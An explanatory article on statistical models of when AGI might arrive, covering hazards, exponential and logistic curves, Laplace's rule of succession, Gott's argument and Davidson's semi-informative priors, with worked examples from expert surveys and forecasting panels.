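# Exponential and Logistic Models of When AGI Arrives

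## Reading a timeline curve: cumulative probability, yearly chance and quantiles

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody knows when, or whether, anyone will build it, so forecasters usually spread their probability over many future years instead of naming a single date. A timeline curve shows the running total of that probability. It starts near zero and climbs, and its height at any year is the probability that AGI has arrived by then. Exponential and logistic models are formulas for this curve. Choosing either one means assuming something about how the chance of arrival changes from year to year. Forecasters need such an assumption because they often have only two or three estimated points and must fill in the rest.

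### What is supposed to arrive

A timeline curve can be interpreted only if the event is specified, and the forecast can depend heavily on how the event is defined. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked 1,714 of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another 774 about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

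The 69-year gap is hard to justify, since machines that are better than people at every task would seem to be better at every occupation too. Grace and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, but they point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the FAOL respondents first had to think about particular jobs such as truck driver and surgeon. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers organisation, offers two more guesses. Respondents may picture a world in which people keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even though machines are better at every task, or they may not have thought carefully. A reader told only that "AI researchers expect it by 2047" would not know that the same survey also yields 2116.

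Other forecasts define their target differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel for which AGI means a commercially available system. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Transformative AI is instead defined by its consequences, as AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Modellers often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND.

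The review distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right. Even specialists confuse these stages. Sarma and colleagues describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents to leave deployment out.

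### One forecast, five ways of reading it

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists these figures as the median answers to one version of the HLMI question in the 2023 survey. Because each median was taken separately, no single respondent may have given all three answers, but together they can show how the tools work.

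The cumulative curve, F(t), gives the total probability that AGI has arrived by time t. Here F(10) = 0.10, F(20) = 0.30 and F(40) = 0.50. The curve can never fall, because if AGI has arrived by one time, it has also arrived by any later time.

The density, f(t), is the slope of that curve. It is the probability per year, as judged from today, that AGI arrives at time t. The curve rises 20 percentage points between years 10 and 20, or 2 points a year on average. It rises an average of 1 point a year in the first decade and between years 20 and 40.

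The hazard measures how likely AGI is to arrive in the next year if it has not arrived already. It is defined as h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)), the density divided by the probability that AGI has not yet arrived. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. AGI arrives in 10 of them during the first decade, which leaves 90. It arrives in 20 of those 90 during the second decade, and in 20 of the remaining 70 over the next two decades.

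To turn these shares into yearly rates, suppose that the hazard stays constant within each interval. After n years at hazard h, a fraction exp(−hn) of the futures still lacks AGI, so h is minus the natural logarithm of the surviving fraction, divided by n:

- Years 0 to 10: −ln(0.90) / 10 = 0.0105, or about 1.1% a year.
- Years 10 to 20: −ln(0.70 / 0.90) / 10 = 0.0251, or about 2.5% a year.
- Years 20 to 40: −ln(0.50 / 0.70) / 20 = 0.0168, or about 1.7% a year.

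The table collects the results (our arithmetic). Its last column holds the log-odds, explained below.

| Interval | F at end | Still without AGI at end | Average density | Average hazard | Log-odds at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0–10 | 10% | 90% | 1 point a year | 1.1% a year | −2.20 |
| Years 10–20 | 30% | 70% | 2 points a year | 2.5% a year | −0.85 |
| Years 20–40 | 50% | 50% | 1 point a year | 1.7% a year | 0 |

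The first and last rows have the same density but different hazards. Seen from today, arrival in year 30 is about as likely as arrival in year 5. But someone who had reached year 30 without AGI, and had learned nothing else, should put the chance for the coming year about 60% higher than the forecaster puts it for year 5. This is because the hazard is the density divided by the probability that AGI has not yet arrived, and that probability is lower by year 30.

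A quantile is the year in which the curve reaches a given probability. The 10% quantile of this forecast is year 10, and the 50% quantile, or median, is year 40. The forecast doesn't extend to the 90% quantile, so estimating it requires an assumption about the hazard after year 40. If the hazard stayed at 1.7% a year, the curve would reach 90% in about year 136; if it went back up to 2.5%, it would get there in about year 104 (our arithmetic). The choice of shape matters much less between the points that people estimated. The probability at year 30 is 40% with a straight line and 41% with a constant hazard.

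The log-odds of a cumulative probability F are the natural logarithm of its odds, F / (1 − F). A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 50% is even odds. A move from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, so it changes the log-odds much more than a move from 50% to 51% does. On a logistic curve the log-odds rise in a straight line with time, which gives a simple test of whether a curve is logistic.

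### What "exponential" can mean

In statistics, an exponential distribution has a constant hazard. Its cumulative curve is F(t) = 1 − exp(−λt), where λ is the yearly chance that AGI arrives if it hasn't already. With λ at 1.7%, the cumulative probability reaches one half after about 41 years. The curve is steepest at the start and then flattens, because the same yearly chance applies to a shrinking probability that AGI has not yet arrived. "Constant-hazard curve" is the safer name, because most people associate "exponential" with something that speeds up.

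People who call a timeline exponential usually mean that the yearly chance of AGI grows by a fixed percentage each year. If that chance is a hazard, the rate of arrival given that AGI has not yet arrived, it can grow indefinitely because a rate has no upper limit. If it is a density, the probability assigned to each year in advance, it cannot, because the probabilities for all years cannot add up to more than 100%. A density that starts at 1 percentage point a year and grows by 10% a year reaches that total in about 25 years (our arithmetic).

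The cumulative probability has even less room to grow exponentially, since a probability of 10% can double only three times without passing 100%. In the example it tripled between year 10 and year 20. At that rate it would reach 90% in year 30 and pass 100% before year 31, whereas the forecaster's figure for year 40 is only 50%. In the forum thread *What's a good probability distribution family (e.g. "log-normal") to use for AGI timelines?*, one participant claimed that the probability of AGI is growing exponentially, another objected that a cumulative probability cannot do so forever, and a reply suggested using odds instead. This works because odds have no upper limit. If the odds keep multiplying every ten years by the factor they gained between years 10 and 20, the probability follows a logistic curve, rising from 30% in year 20 to 62% in year 30 and 86% in year 40 without ever reaching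 100% (our arithmetic).

"Exponential" also describes the growth of a capability, which is not a probability. One common measure is the length of task that AI agents complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes human professionals. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace recently. If, for illustration, AGI required tasks a thousand times as long as today's, it would be about ten doublings away, or just under six years at seven months per doubling. A forecaster sure of both the requirement and the pace would draw a curve that jumps from 0 to 1 at that date. Real timeline curves rise gradually because forecasters are unsure of both.

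### What "logistic" can mean

A logistic forecast gives the probability that AGI arrives by date t as F(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − μ)/s)). The median date is μ, and the log-odds rise by 1 every s years, so a larger s makes the distribution wider. The curve is S-shaped and symmetric about its median. It flattens at the top because little probability remains to be added, which doesn't imply that technical progress slows.

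People also call a capability logistic when it grows quickly and then levels off. Scores on tests with a maximum mark behave this way. On a widely used exam of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, the best models went from about 44% in 2020 to more than 86% by 2024, as Sarma and colleagues recount, and then bunched together close to the level of human experts. The test itself sets that ceiling. If the underlying ability levelled off below human level, AGI would not arrive by that route, and the cumulative probability curve should flatten far below 100%. An S-curve can therefore represent near-certain arrival or no arrival, depending on what the vertical axis measures.

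### "Never", and forecasts with a condition attached

A forecaster's curve need not reach 100%. If someone gives a 20% chance that AGI never arrives, their curve levels off at 80%. The median is still the date when the curve crosses 50%, and a curve that levels off below 50% has no median. In a forecast that includes "never", the hazard, or yearly chance of arrival, eventually falls towards zero, even if it rose for decades at first, because "never" takes up a growing share of the remaining probability. For example, once 72 of the 80 points have passed without an arrival, 8 points remain on a later date and 20 on "never", so the chance of "never" has risen to 71% (our arithmetic).

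Conditional forecasts leave out this part of the curve. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% probability of agreement and, on the condition that it happens, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Headlines tend to report the 2050 figure, but the condition has only an 80% chance of being met, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and puts the unconditional median around 2057 or 2058 (our arithmetic). These results are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers. The remaining 20% includes both arrival after 2100 and no arrival, which the published figures do not separate.

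A conditional curve also inflates the hazard. Between 2050 and 2065, the panel's conditional figures imply an average hazard of 4.6% a year, while the unconditional ones imply 2.7% (our arithmetic). Because the conditional curve must reach 100% by the end of 2099, its hazard rises sharply in the final years regardless of what the panel believes about progress. It is therefore better to multiply the conditional figures by the probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2099 before fitting an exponential or logistic curve to them.

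The HLMI forecast of 2047 assumes that science continues without disruption, so a reader who thinks a war or a lasting ban could halt research has to lower the curve to reflect their own estimate of that risk.

### Whose probabilities these are

Actuaries calculate hazards by counting deaths among large numbers of people of the same age. There are no such counts for AGI because it is a one-time event that has not happened, as Sarma and colleagues stress, and there are no resolved forecasts of it against which to score anyone. A hazard of 2.5% a year is therefore a degree of belief, the rate at which a forecaster would be willing to bet, and two forecasters can hold very different ones without either contradicting an observed frequency. We can check such beliefs for consistency and look at a forecaster's record on questions that have already closed, but according to the review, skill at short,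 well-specified questions is unlikely to carry over to this one.

The degrees of belief come from several kinds of work, which Sarma and colleagues sort by method:

- Expert surveys ask researchers directly for years or probabilities.
- Forecasting platforms and prediction markets pool the estimates of many participants. On Metaculus, one such platform, the median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though its criteria for AGI set a lower bar than many definitions.
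- Compute models estimate how much computing power AGI would need and when developers will have it. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's from 2020, had a median around 2050, and later analyses with updated trends give central estimates around 2030.
- Trend extrapolation extends measured series, such as task length, towards a level that the forecaster takes to matter.

All these kinds of estimates have shifted toward earlier dates in recent years. The review treats this as a stronger signal because the methods are independent, but that seems to overstate their independence. The review also warns that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, and survey respondents and platform users can see the same trends that the modellers extrapolate.

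## A constant yearly chance: the exponential distribution and its uncertain-rate variants

The simplest timeline curve is the constant-hazard curve, F(t) = 1 − exp(−λt), where λ is the hazard. In a short time dt, AGI arrives in a fraction λ·dt of the futures that still lack it. The share of futures without AGI therefore shrinks in proportion to its own size, so it decays exponentially, from 1 at the start to exp(−λt) at time t. F(t) is the share in which AGI has arrived by then.

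With λ at 2% a year, the probability of AGI is 9.5% after 5 years, 18% after 10, 33% after 20 and 63% after 50. A straight line rising 2 points a year would give 10%, 20%, 40% and 100%. The two are close at first because AGI has arrived in few of the possible futures, so the 2% yearly chance still applies to nearly all of them. The density, λ·exp(−λt), starts at 2 points a year and falls to 1.3 after 20 years and 0.7 after 50. It is highest today for any value of λ, even one that puts the median decades away.

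The curve reaches a probability q at time −ln(1 − q)/λ, which puts the 10% quantile at 0.105/λ, the median at 0.693/λ and the 90% quantile at 2.303/λ. λ cancels in the ratios between these times, so the median is always 6.58 times as far away as the 10% quantile, and the 90% quantile is 3.32 times as far away as the median. Changing λ only stretches or compresses the curve in time, so one quantile determines all the others. Someone who assumes a constant hazard and gives AGI a 10% chance within 5 years must put the median 33 years away and the 90% quantile 109 years away (our arithmetic).

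### A discovery that could come at any time

If the hazard is constant, the remaining wait for AGI has the same distribution after 20 years without it as it had at the start, just as an old radioactive atom is no more likely to decay in the next year than a new one. This would make sense if AGI depended on a single insight that could occur to somebody on any day, with no partial progress along the way. Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, attributes a similar view to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the arrival of AI depends on one crucial idea and is therefore unpredictable.

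Even then, the hazard stays constant only if the search effort does. Turchin replies that the chance of finding the idea depends on how many researchers are looking. If so, the hazard would rise as the field grows. The constant-hazard curve also requires knowing λ, the rate at which undiscovered ideas turn up, and nobody knows it.

### When the rate is unknown

Suppose a forecaster thinks that the hazard is constant but gives equal probability to 5% a year and 0.5% a year. The average hazard today is then 2.75%. The chance of going 50 years without AGI is 8% at the high rate and 78% at the low rate. If that happens, the forecaster should give the high rate a probability of about 10%, which lowers the average hazard to 0.9%. The average falls because the long wait is evidence that the rate was low all along, not because research has become harder.

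Uncertainty about λ therefore produces a falling hazard and a heavy tail. In the example, the probability that AGI takes more than 200 years is 18%, compared with 0.4% if the hazard were known to be 2.75% (our arithmetic).

Laplace's rule of succession extends this to a range of possible rates. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown probability p of producing AGI, and initially assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives 1/(n + 1), or 1/(n + m + 1) for n + m failures. Dividing the second average by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the probability that a run of n failures continues for m more years. The chance of success within those m years is therefore m/(n + m + 1). Zabell (1989) gives the equivalent formula for an urn, in which the chance that all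 n balls are black, if the first m drawn are black, is (m + 1)/(n + 1).

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes 70 failed years by 2026. The rule then gives AGI a chance of 1/72, or 1.4%, in the next year and 20/91, or 22%, within 20 years. The 10% quantile is about 8 years away, the median 71 years (in 2097), and the 90% quantile 639 years (our arithmetic). Each of the last two is nine times as far away as the one before, so the tail is much heavier than on a constant-hazard curve. The odds of arrival within m years are m/71, so they grow by the same amount each year, whereas on a logistic curve they would grow by the same factor.

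Laplace's rule has a heavy tail, but it assigns zero probability to AGI never arriving. However long the failures have lasted, the probability that they continue falls to zero as m grows without limit. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (*Statistical Science*, 2024) describes this kind of consequence as apparently counterintuitive.

### Removing the choice of time unit

The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in a region for a decade and want the chance of another quiet decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Their answers differ because they unknowingly started from different assumptions. Before any observations, the rule gives a quiet decade a probability of 1/2 if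 the trial is a decade and only 1/11 if it is a year.

Sevilla and Erdil replace the separate trials with continuous time, in which events arrive at an unknown rate λ. They look for a prior distribution over λ that stays the same whether one measures time in days or decades. Only a density proportional to 1/λ has this property, but its total is infinite, and updating it on a record with no events still doesn't produce a proper probability distribution. They solve this by adding one "virtual success", as if the event had already happened once.

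After T years without the event, the resulting density over λ is T·exp(−Tλ), with an average rate of 1/T. For any particular λ, the chance of t more years without the event is exp(−λt). Averaging over all values of λ gives

P(no event in the next t years) = 1 / (1 + t/T).

The curve is a blend of constant-hazard curves, and its hazard, 1/(T + t), falls steadily. The tail is so heavy that the average waiting time is infinite. Sevilla and Erdil reach the same formula by cutting the trials in Laplace's rule into ever smaller pieces.

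For AGI, with T at 70 years, the formula gives 1.4% for the next year and 22% within 20 years, almost the same as the yearly version. Laplace's rule with decades as trials gives 20% within 20 years (our arithmetic), so after this many failed years the choice of unit hardly affects the forecast. The starting assumption is still a problem. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the virtual success treats very low rates as unlikely, which makes the formula a poor guide when the record is short and there was good reason to expect a long wait.

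*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* raises a similar objection to treating all values of p as equally likely. On that assumption, p is no more likely to be between 0 and 0.0001 than between 0.3456 and 0.3457. But it is easy to think of processes that rarely succeed, and AGI research could be one of them.

### Gott's argument from a random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at the same curve in 1993 without assuming anything about rates. Suppose an observer comes across a process at a random moment between its start and its end. The share of its total duration that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If n years have passed, no more than m years remain exactly when that share is at least n/(n + m), and the probability of this is m/(n + m). The process therefore has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Sevilla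 and Erdil note that their virtual success has the same effect as assuming an observer who is equally likely to appear at any point in time.

Turchin applies this formula to AI research, which he dates from 1951. By 2018 it had lasted 67 years, so he gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2085. He finds this surprisingly close to the median of 2062 in an expert survey, but the dates are 23 years apart. The formula's central 95% range for the remaining wait is also very wide, from less than 2 years to about 2,600 years (our arithmetic).

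He calls the estimate speculative and raises two objections. One is that the number of AI researchers had recently grown about tenfold. If the yearly chance of finding the right idea grew tenfold too, the remaining wait might be about 7 years instead of 67, which would move the date up to 2025. That year has passed without AGI. One missed date is weak evidence against the reasoning behind it, but the 60-year shift shows how much the estimate depends on assuming that a year of research in the 1950s had the same chance of success as a year today.

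Turchin also objects that people who ask about AI timelines are not spread evenly over the history of the field. He estimates that interest in this style of reasoning doubles every 5 to 10 years, so a randomly chosen person who uses it probably lives near the end of that growth. He infers that either AI or some other global catastrophe will come soon. The inference is fragile, because people in earlier decades could have reasoned the same way and would have been wrong.

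Davidson raises a more general objection in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. Gott's rule implies that a building that has stood for a month will probably last about another month, even though we know that most buildings stand for much longer. The rule works only when a process has already lasted so long that its age outweighs what we knew about it beforehand. The same criticism applies to AGI, because ambitious research projects usually take a long time.

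### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who has been in isolation since 1956 and learns each year only what resources are going into AI research and that AGI does not yet exist. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

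After 64 years of research without AGI by the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI in the next 16 years. But it would also have given a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Its forecast for 2036 is too high partly because these initial probabilities are so high.

Davidson therefore makes the chance of success on the first trial an input, which he calls the first-trial probability. If it is 1/N, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is 1/(N + n/v), where v, the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. After 50 failures, the chance on the next trial falls to 1/600 if v is 0.1, to 1/150 if v is 1, and only to 1/105 if v is 10. Davidson considers the first drop too large and the last too small, and he prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1.

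He replaces Laplace's flat distribution over p with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The number of trials needed to reach AGI then follows a beta-geometric distribution. When v = 1, the probability that success comes on trial n is (N − 1)/[(N + n − 2)(N + n − 1)], and the median is N − 1 trials. After n failures, the chance of success within m more trials is m/(N + n + m − 1).

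Setting N to 2 recovers Laplace's rule. Raising N from 2 to 300 has the same effect on the forecast as adding 298 years of failure to the record. The table shows how much the choice of N affects the forecast when each trial is a calendar year and v is 1. The third column gives Davidson's results, and we calculated the others.

| First-trial probability | AGI within 100 years of 1956, as judged in 1956 | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 | AGI by 2046, given none by 2026 |
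|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 22% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

The distribution still has a heavy tail. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, AGI has a 20% chance of taking more than 1,200 years of effort, or 33% if v is 0.5.

#### Choosing the first-trial probability

To choose N, Davidson compares AGI with four groups of cases. He gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but he picked them from fields that succeeded, so he adjusts the probability downwards. His cautious estimate from this group is 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of success in a century, and his optimistic one is 1/50.

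Technologies that transform work and society are much rarer. If there have been two so far, as he assumes, the first-trial probability should be below 1/130. He derives another upper limit from the technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. If ten of those would be transformative, a high first-trial probability for each would imply an implausible number of revolutions per decade, so he suggests a limit between 1/100 and 1/300.

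His best data concern famous mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. He considers this the least relevant comparison, because proving a theorem is unlike building AGI. Overall, he favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He describes all four arguments as fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

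#### Counting research and computing power instead of years

A year of AI research involved far more people and machines in 2020 than in the 1950s, so Davidson repeats the calculation with two other kinds of trial. In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He uses percentages because the effort AGI requires could, as far as he knows, lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, each year contains the same number of trials, so the hazard still falls over time.

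He sets the new first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as it would using calendar years. AI research was growing at about 11% a year, which gives roughly two and a half times as many trials per year (our arithmetic). This increases the number of past failures, which lowers the forecast, but also the number of future trials, which raises it by more. The central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

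In the other version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. Davidson assumes that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and that the most expensive training run would cost either $100 million or $100 billion by then. He averages four ways of setting the first-trial probability and gets 15%. Two of the four count trials only from the amount of computation that a human brain performs in about two weeks. Developers had passed that level only recently, so few failed trials counted against AGI.

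#### Combining the models

Davidson's central forecast starts with a weight of 30% on each of the three kinds of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then updates the weights to account for the fact that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. He multiplies each weight by the model's probability of that outcome and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000, with calendar years as trials. The probability of no AGI by 2020 was 61% under the first and 94% under the second. Updating on that outcome changes the weights to 39% and 61%, which lowers the combined chance of AGI by 2036 from 5.2% to 4.4%. If the forecaster also gives some weight to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, that weight rises with every year without AGI, because the hypothesis makes that outcome certain. Including it also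 fixes a flaw in Laplace's rule, which gives no probability to AGI never arriving.

The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With inputs that Davidson considers extreme but still reasonable, the range is 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100. He also gives a version for readers who were confident that AGI would not arrive by 2025. This version, which applies now that 2025 has passed, lowers the central figure for 2036 to 4.6%.

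The long record of failure contributes little to these low numbers. If the first-trial probability is 1/1000, 64 failures reduce the yearly chance only to 1/1064. Anyone who uses this method to argue for a chance of 1% or 2% is relying mainly on a belief that AGI was always likely to take many centuries.

### Objections to the reference classes, the start date and the trials

The choice of comparison cases is the weakest part of the method, because it informs the first-trial probability, which affects the result more than any other input. Reviewers suggested other groups, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would give a much lower probability. A related worry is that the method would make any wild event seem likely. Davidson replies that AGI is different because a serious scientific field is trying to build it, most experts think it feasible,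 and humans show that general intelligence can exist. These are good reasons to exclude alchemy, but they don't determine whether the first-trial probability should be 1/100 or 1/1000, a choice that changes the forecast for 2036 about sixfold.

The start date is also open to dispute. One could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since civilisation began. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a failure would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. Davidson replies that an ancient year should count for much less than a modern one. If he weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 amounts to only 139 to 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the estimate then falls from 4.2% to about 3%.

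A later start has the opposite effect. Around 2000, computing power comparable to the brain's first became available for about $1 billion. Starting then raises the estimate from 8.9% to 12% for a first-trial probability of 1/100, but only from 4.2% to 4.8% for 1/300. The start date matters most to people who started out optimistic, because years of failure lower their estimates the most.

A deeper objection to a constant yearly chance is that developers probably have to solve several problems, often in a particular order, so AGI was much less likely in 1957 than in 1990. Davidson tests models in which AGI requires many separate achievements, so the hazard starts near zero, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. If he keeps the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%, requiring two achievements raises the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raises it to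 6.9%.

This reply depends on not knowing how many achievements are still missing. With Laplace's starting assumption, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one achievement remains, 4% if two independent ones do and 0.8% if three do. Someone who can judge what today's systems still lack should therefore use that knowledge, but the method deliberately excludes all evidence about what AI systems can do. Davidson presents his result as a starting point for this reason. The expert panel described earlier gave an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, four times his central figure for AGI by that date. The definitions differ, but much of the gap presumably reflects evidence that his method excludes.

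The method is also poorly suited to expressing any belief about when AGI is due. Suppose a forecaster is sure AGI needs more than 10²⁰ computing operations and 90% confident that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. If each tenfold increase is a trial, the framework puts more than half the probability below 10²³, because the tail is heavy and only a very high chance at the start can leave just 10% above 10⁴⁰. It also cannot represent a forecast that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070. Every blend of constant-hazard curves has its highest density at the start, so a forecast that peaks decades from now requires a rising hazard.

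## A growing yearly chance: exponential growth and the logistic curve

Turchin argues that the hazard rises steeply. In the 2021 version of his article, he writes that the probability of creating AGI is most likely "distributed exponentially in time", and that the accumulated probability follows a very steep logistic curve. He means that the yearly chance grows, not that it stays constant as in a standard exponential distribution. For example, if people expect AI within five years, he says it is more likely to appear in the fifth year than in the first. In an earlier version, *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, published in *Futures* in 2019, Turchin makes the same contrast without the formula, treating the yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war as constant, at around 1%, and the chance of AI as growing quickly.

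Strictly, Turchin's sentence describes two different curves. An exponentially rising hazard and a logistic curve are almost identical while the probability is small, but they diverge around the median. The difference matters a great deal for estimating how likely AGI is to arrive late, though it hardly affects Turchin's own purpose, since he wants planners to prepare for the earliest plausible date.

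### Why the chance might grow

If AGI depends on a single insight, the yearly chance of finding it grows with the number of researchers. Turchin cites a roughly tenfold rise in machine-learning enrolment at major universities between 2007 and 2017, and a ninefold rise in AI papers between 1996 and 2017. He concludes that the number of AI researchers grows about tenfold a decade, so 10 to 15 years of growth would produce as much research as 100 years at a constant level. Assuming that this growth started in 2012 and that AI would otherwise have arrived by the end of the century, he estimates that it will first appear between 2022 and 2027, a period that has now mostly passed.

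The compression is calculated correctly, since work that would take a century at constant effort takes about 14 years if effort grows tenfold a decade. The growth rate is less secure. Turchin gives a doubling time of 2.2 years, but tenfold growth a decade means doubling every 3.0 years. The ninefold rise in papers took 21 years, which is a doubling time of 6.6 years. At that pace, the century of work would take 23 years (our arithmetic).

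His other argument concerns computing power. OpenAI found in 2018 that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Turchin attributes this to cheaper chips, larger budgets and hardware specialised for AI, which multiply one another's effects. More computing power would help even if AGI depended on finding the right idea, because researchers could test more ideas, including "crazy" ones. He notes that most of the ideas in deep learning were well known by the 1990s, when nobody had the hardware to try them properly.

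But Turchin also argues that large companies already have enough computing power for human-level AI, which would make algorithms the main limit. If so, doubling computing power again would not necessarily double the chance of AGI. He concedes that research has diminishing returns, because nobody can read every paper or test every idea. He also expects a major technological surprise about once a decade, so he trusts current trends for the next few years but not for the next 10 to 20. A curve that depends on steady growth beyond the next few years extrapolates further than he would.

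### A hazard that grows by a fixed percentage

Suppose the hazard is h₀ today and grows exponentially at rate g, so that h(t) = h₀·exp(gt). Adding up the hazard from now until time t gives

H(t) = (h₀/g)(exp(gt) − 1).

The share of futures that still lack AGI is exp(−H), just as it was exp(−λt) when the hazard was constant. The cumulative curve is therefore

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(h₀/g)(exp(gt) − 1)).

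Actuaries know this as the Gompertz curve and use it to describe how death rates rise with age. Once the hazard has been growing for a while, the −1 makes little difference, and the accumulated hazard H doubles at regular intervals. F reaches 10% when H is 0.105, 50% when H is 0.693 and 99% when H is 4.605. Each step multiplies H by about 6.6, or 2.7 doublings, so the curve takes about as long to go from 10% to 50% as from 50% to 99%.

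A participant in the forum thread *What's a good probability distribution family (e.g. "log-normal") to use for AGI* proposed a forecast of 10% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040. This forecast requires the cumulative hazard H to rise by 0.588 from 2030 to 2035 and by 3.912 from 2035 to 2040, 6.66 times as much. The hazard must therefore grow by 46% a year, doubling about every 1.8 years. It is 3.9% a year in 2030, 26% in 2035 and 174% in 2040 (our arithmetic). The hazard can exceed 100% a year because it is a rate; if it stayed at 174%, the average wait for AGI would be about seven months.

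When asked for a mechanism, the participant supposed that Moore's law holds and that the risk is proportional to the available computing power, with an unknown coefficient. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A hazard that doubled every two years would take 5.4 years to go from 10% to 50%, close to the five years in the forecast. The participant concluded that there is no real difference between a 10% and a 90% chance of AGI in 2040, because AGI would arrive in the 2040s either way. That depends on the growth rate. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 doublings, or about 9 years if the hazard doubles every two years, but 29 years if it doubles as slowly as the number of AI papers in Turchin's figures (our arithmetic).

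### Where the logistic curve differs

On a logistic curve with median μ and width s, the odds of AGI at time t are exp((t − μ)/s), so they grow exponentially. The slope of the cumulative curve is

f = F(1 − F)/s,

and dividing by 1 − F gives the hazard

h = F/s.

While F is small, 1 − F is close to 1, so the density is also about F/s. Probability, density and hazard then all grow by nearly the same percentage each year. As F approaches 1, the hazard levels off at 1/s. At the median, it is half that level.

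A direct comparison helps. Let x be a quantity that grows by a fixed percentage each year. With an exponentially rising hazard that began long ago, the share of futures without AGI is exp(−x). On a logistic curve it is 1/(1 + x). Both expressions are close to 1 − x when x is small (our arithmetic):

| x | F with an exponentially rising hazard | F on a logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
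| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 33% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 2 | 86% | 67% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 83% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 91% |

A logistic curve through the forum forecast's 10% in 2030 and 50% in 2035 reaches only 90% by 2040, because the odds grow ninefold every five years. It reaches 99% in about 2045. Its hazard is 4.4% a year in 2030 and 22% in 2035, much like the other curve's, but it is only 40% in 2040 and never exceeds 44% (our arithmetic). The two curves differ clearly only at later dates, so someone who gives only a 10% date and a median hasn't said which one they believe in.

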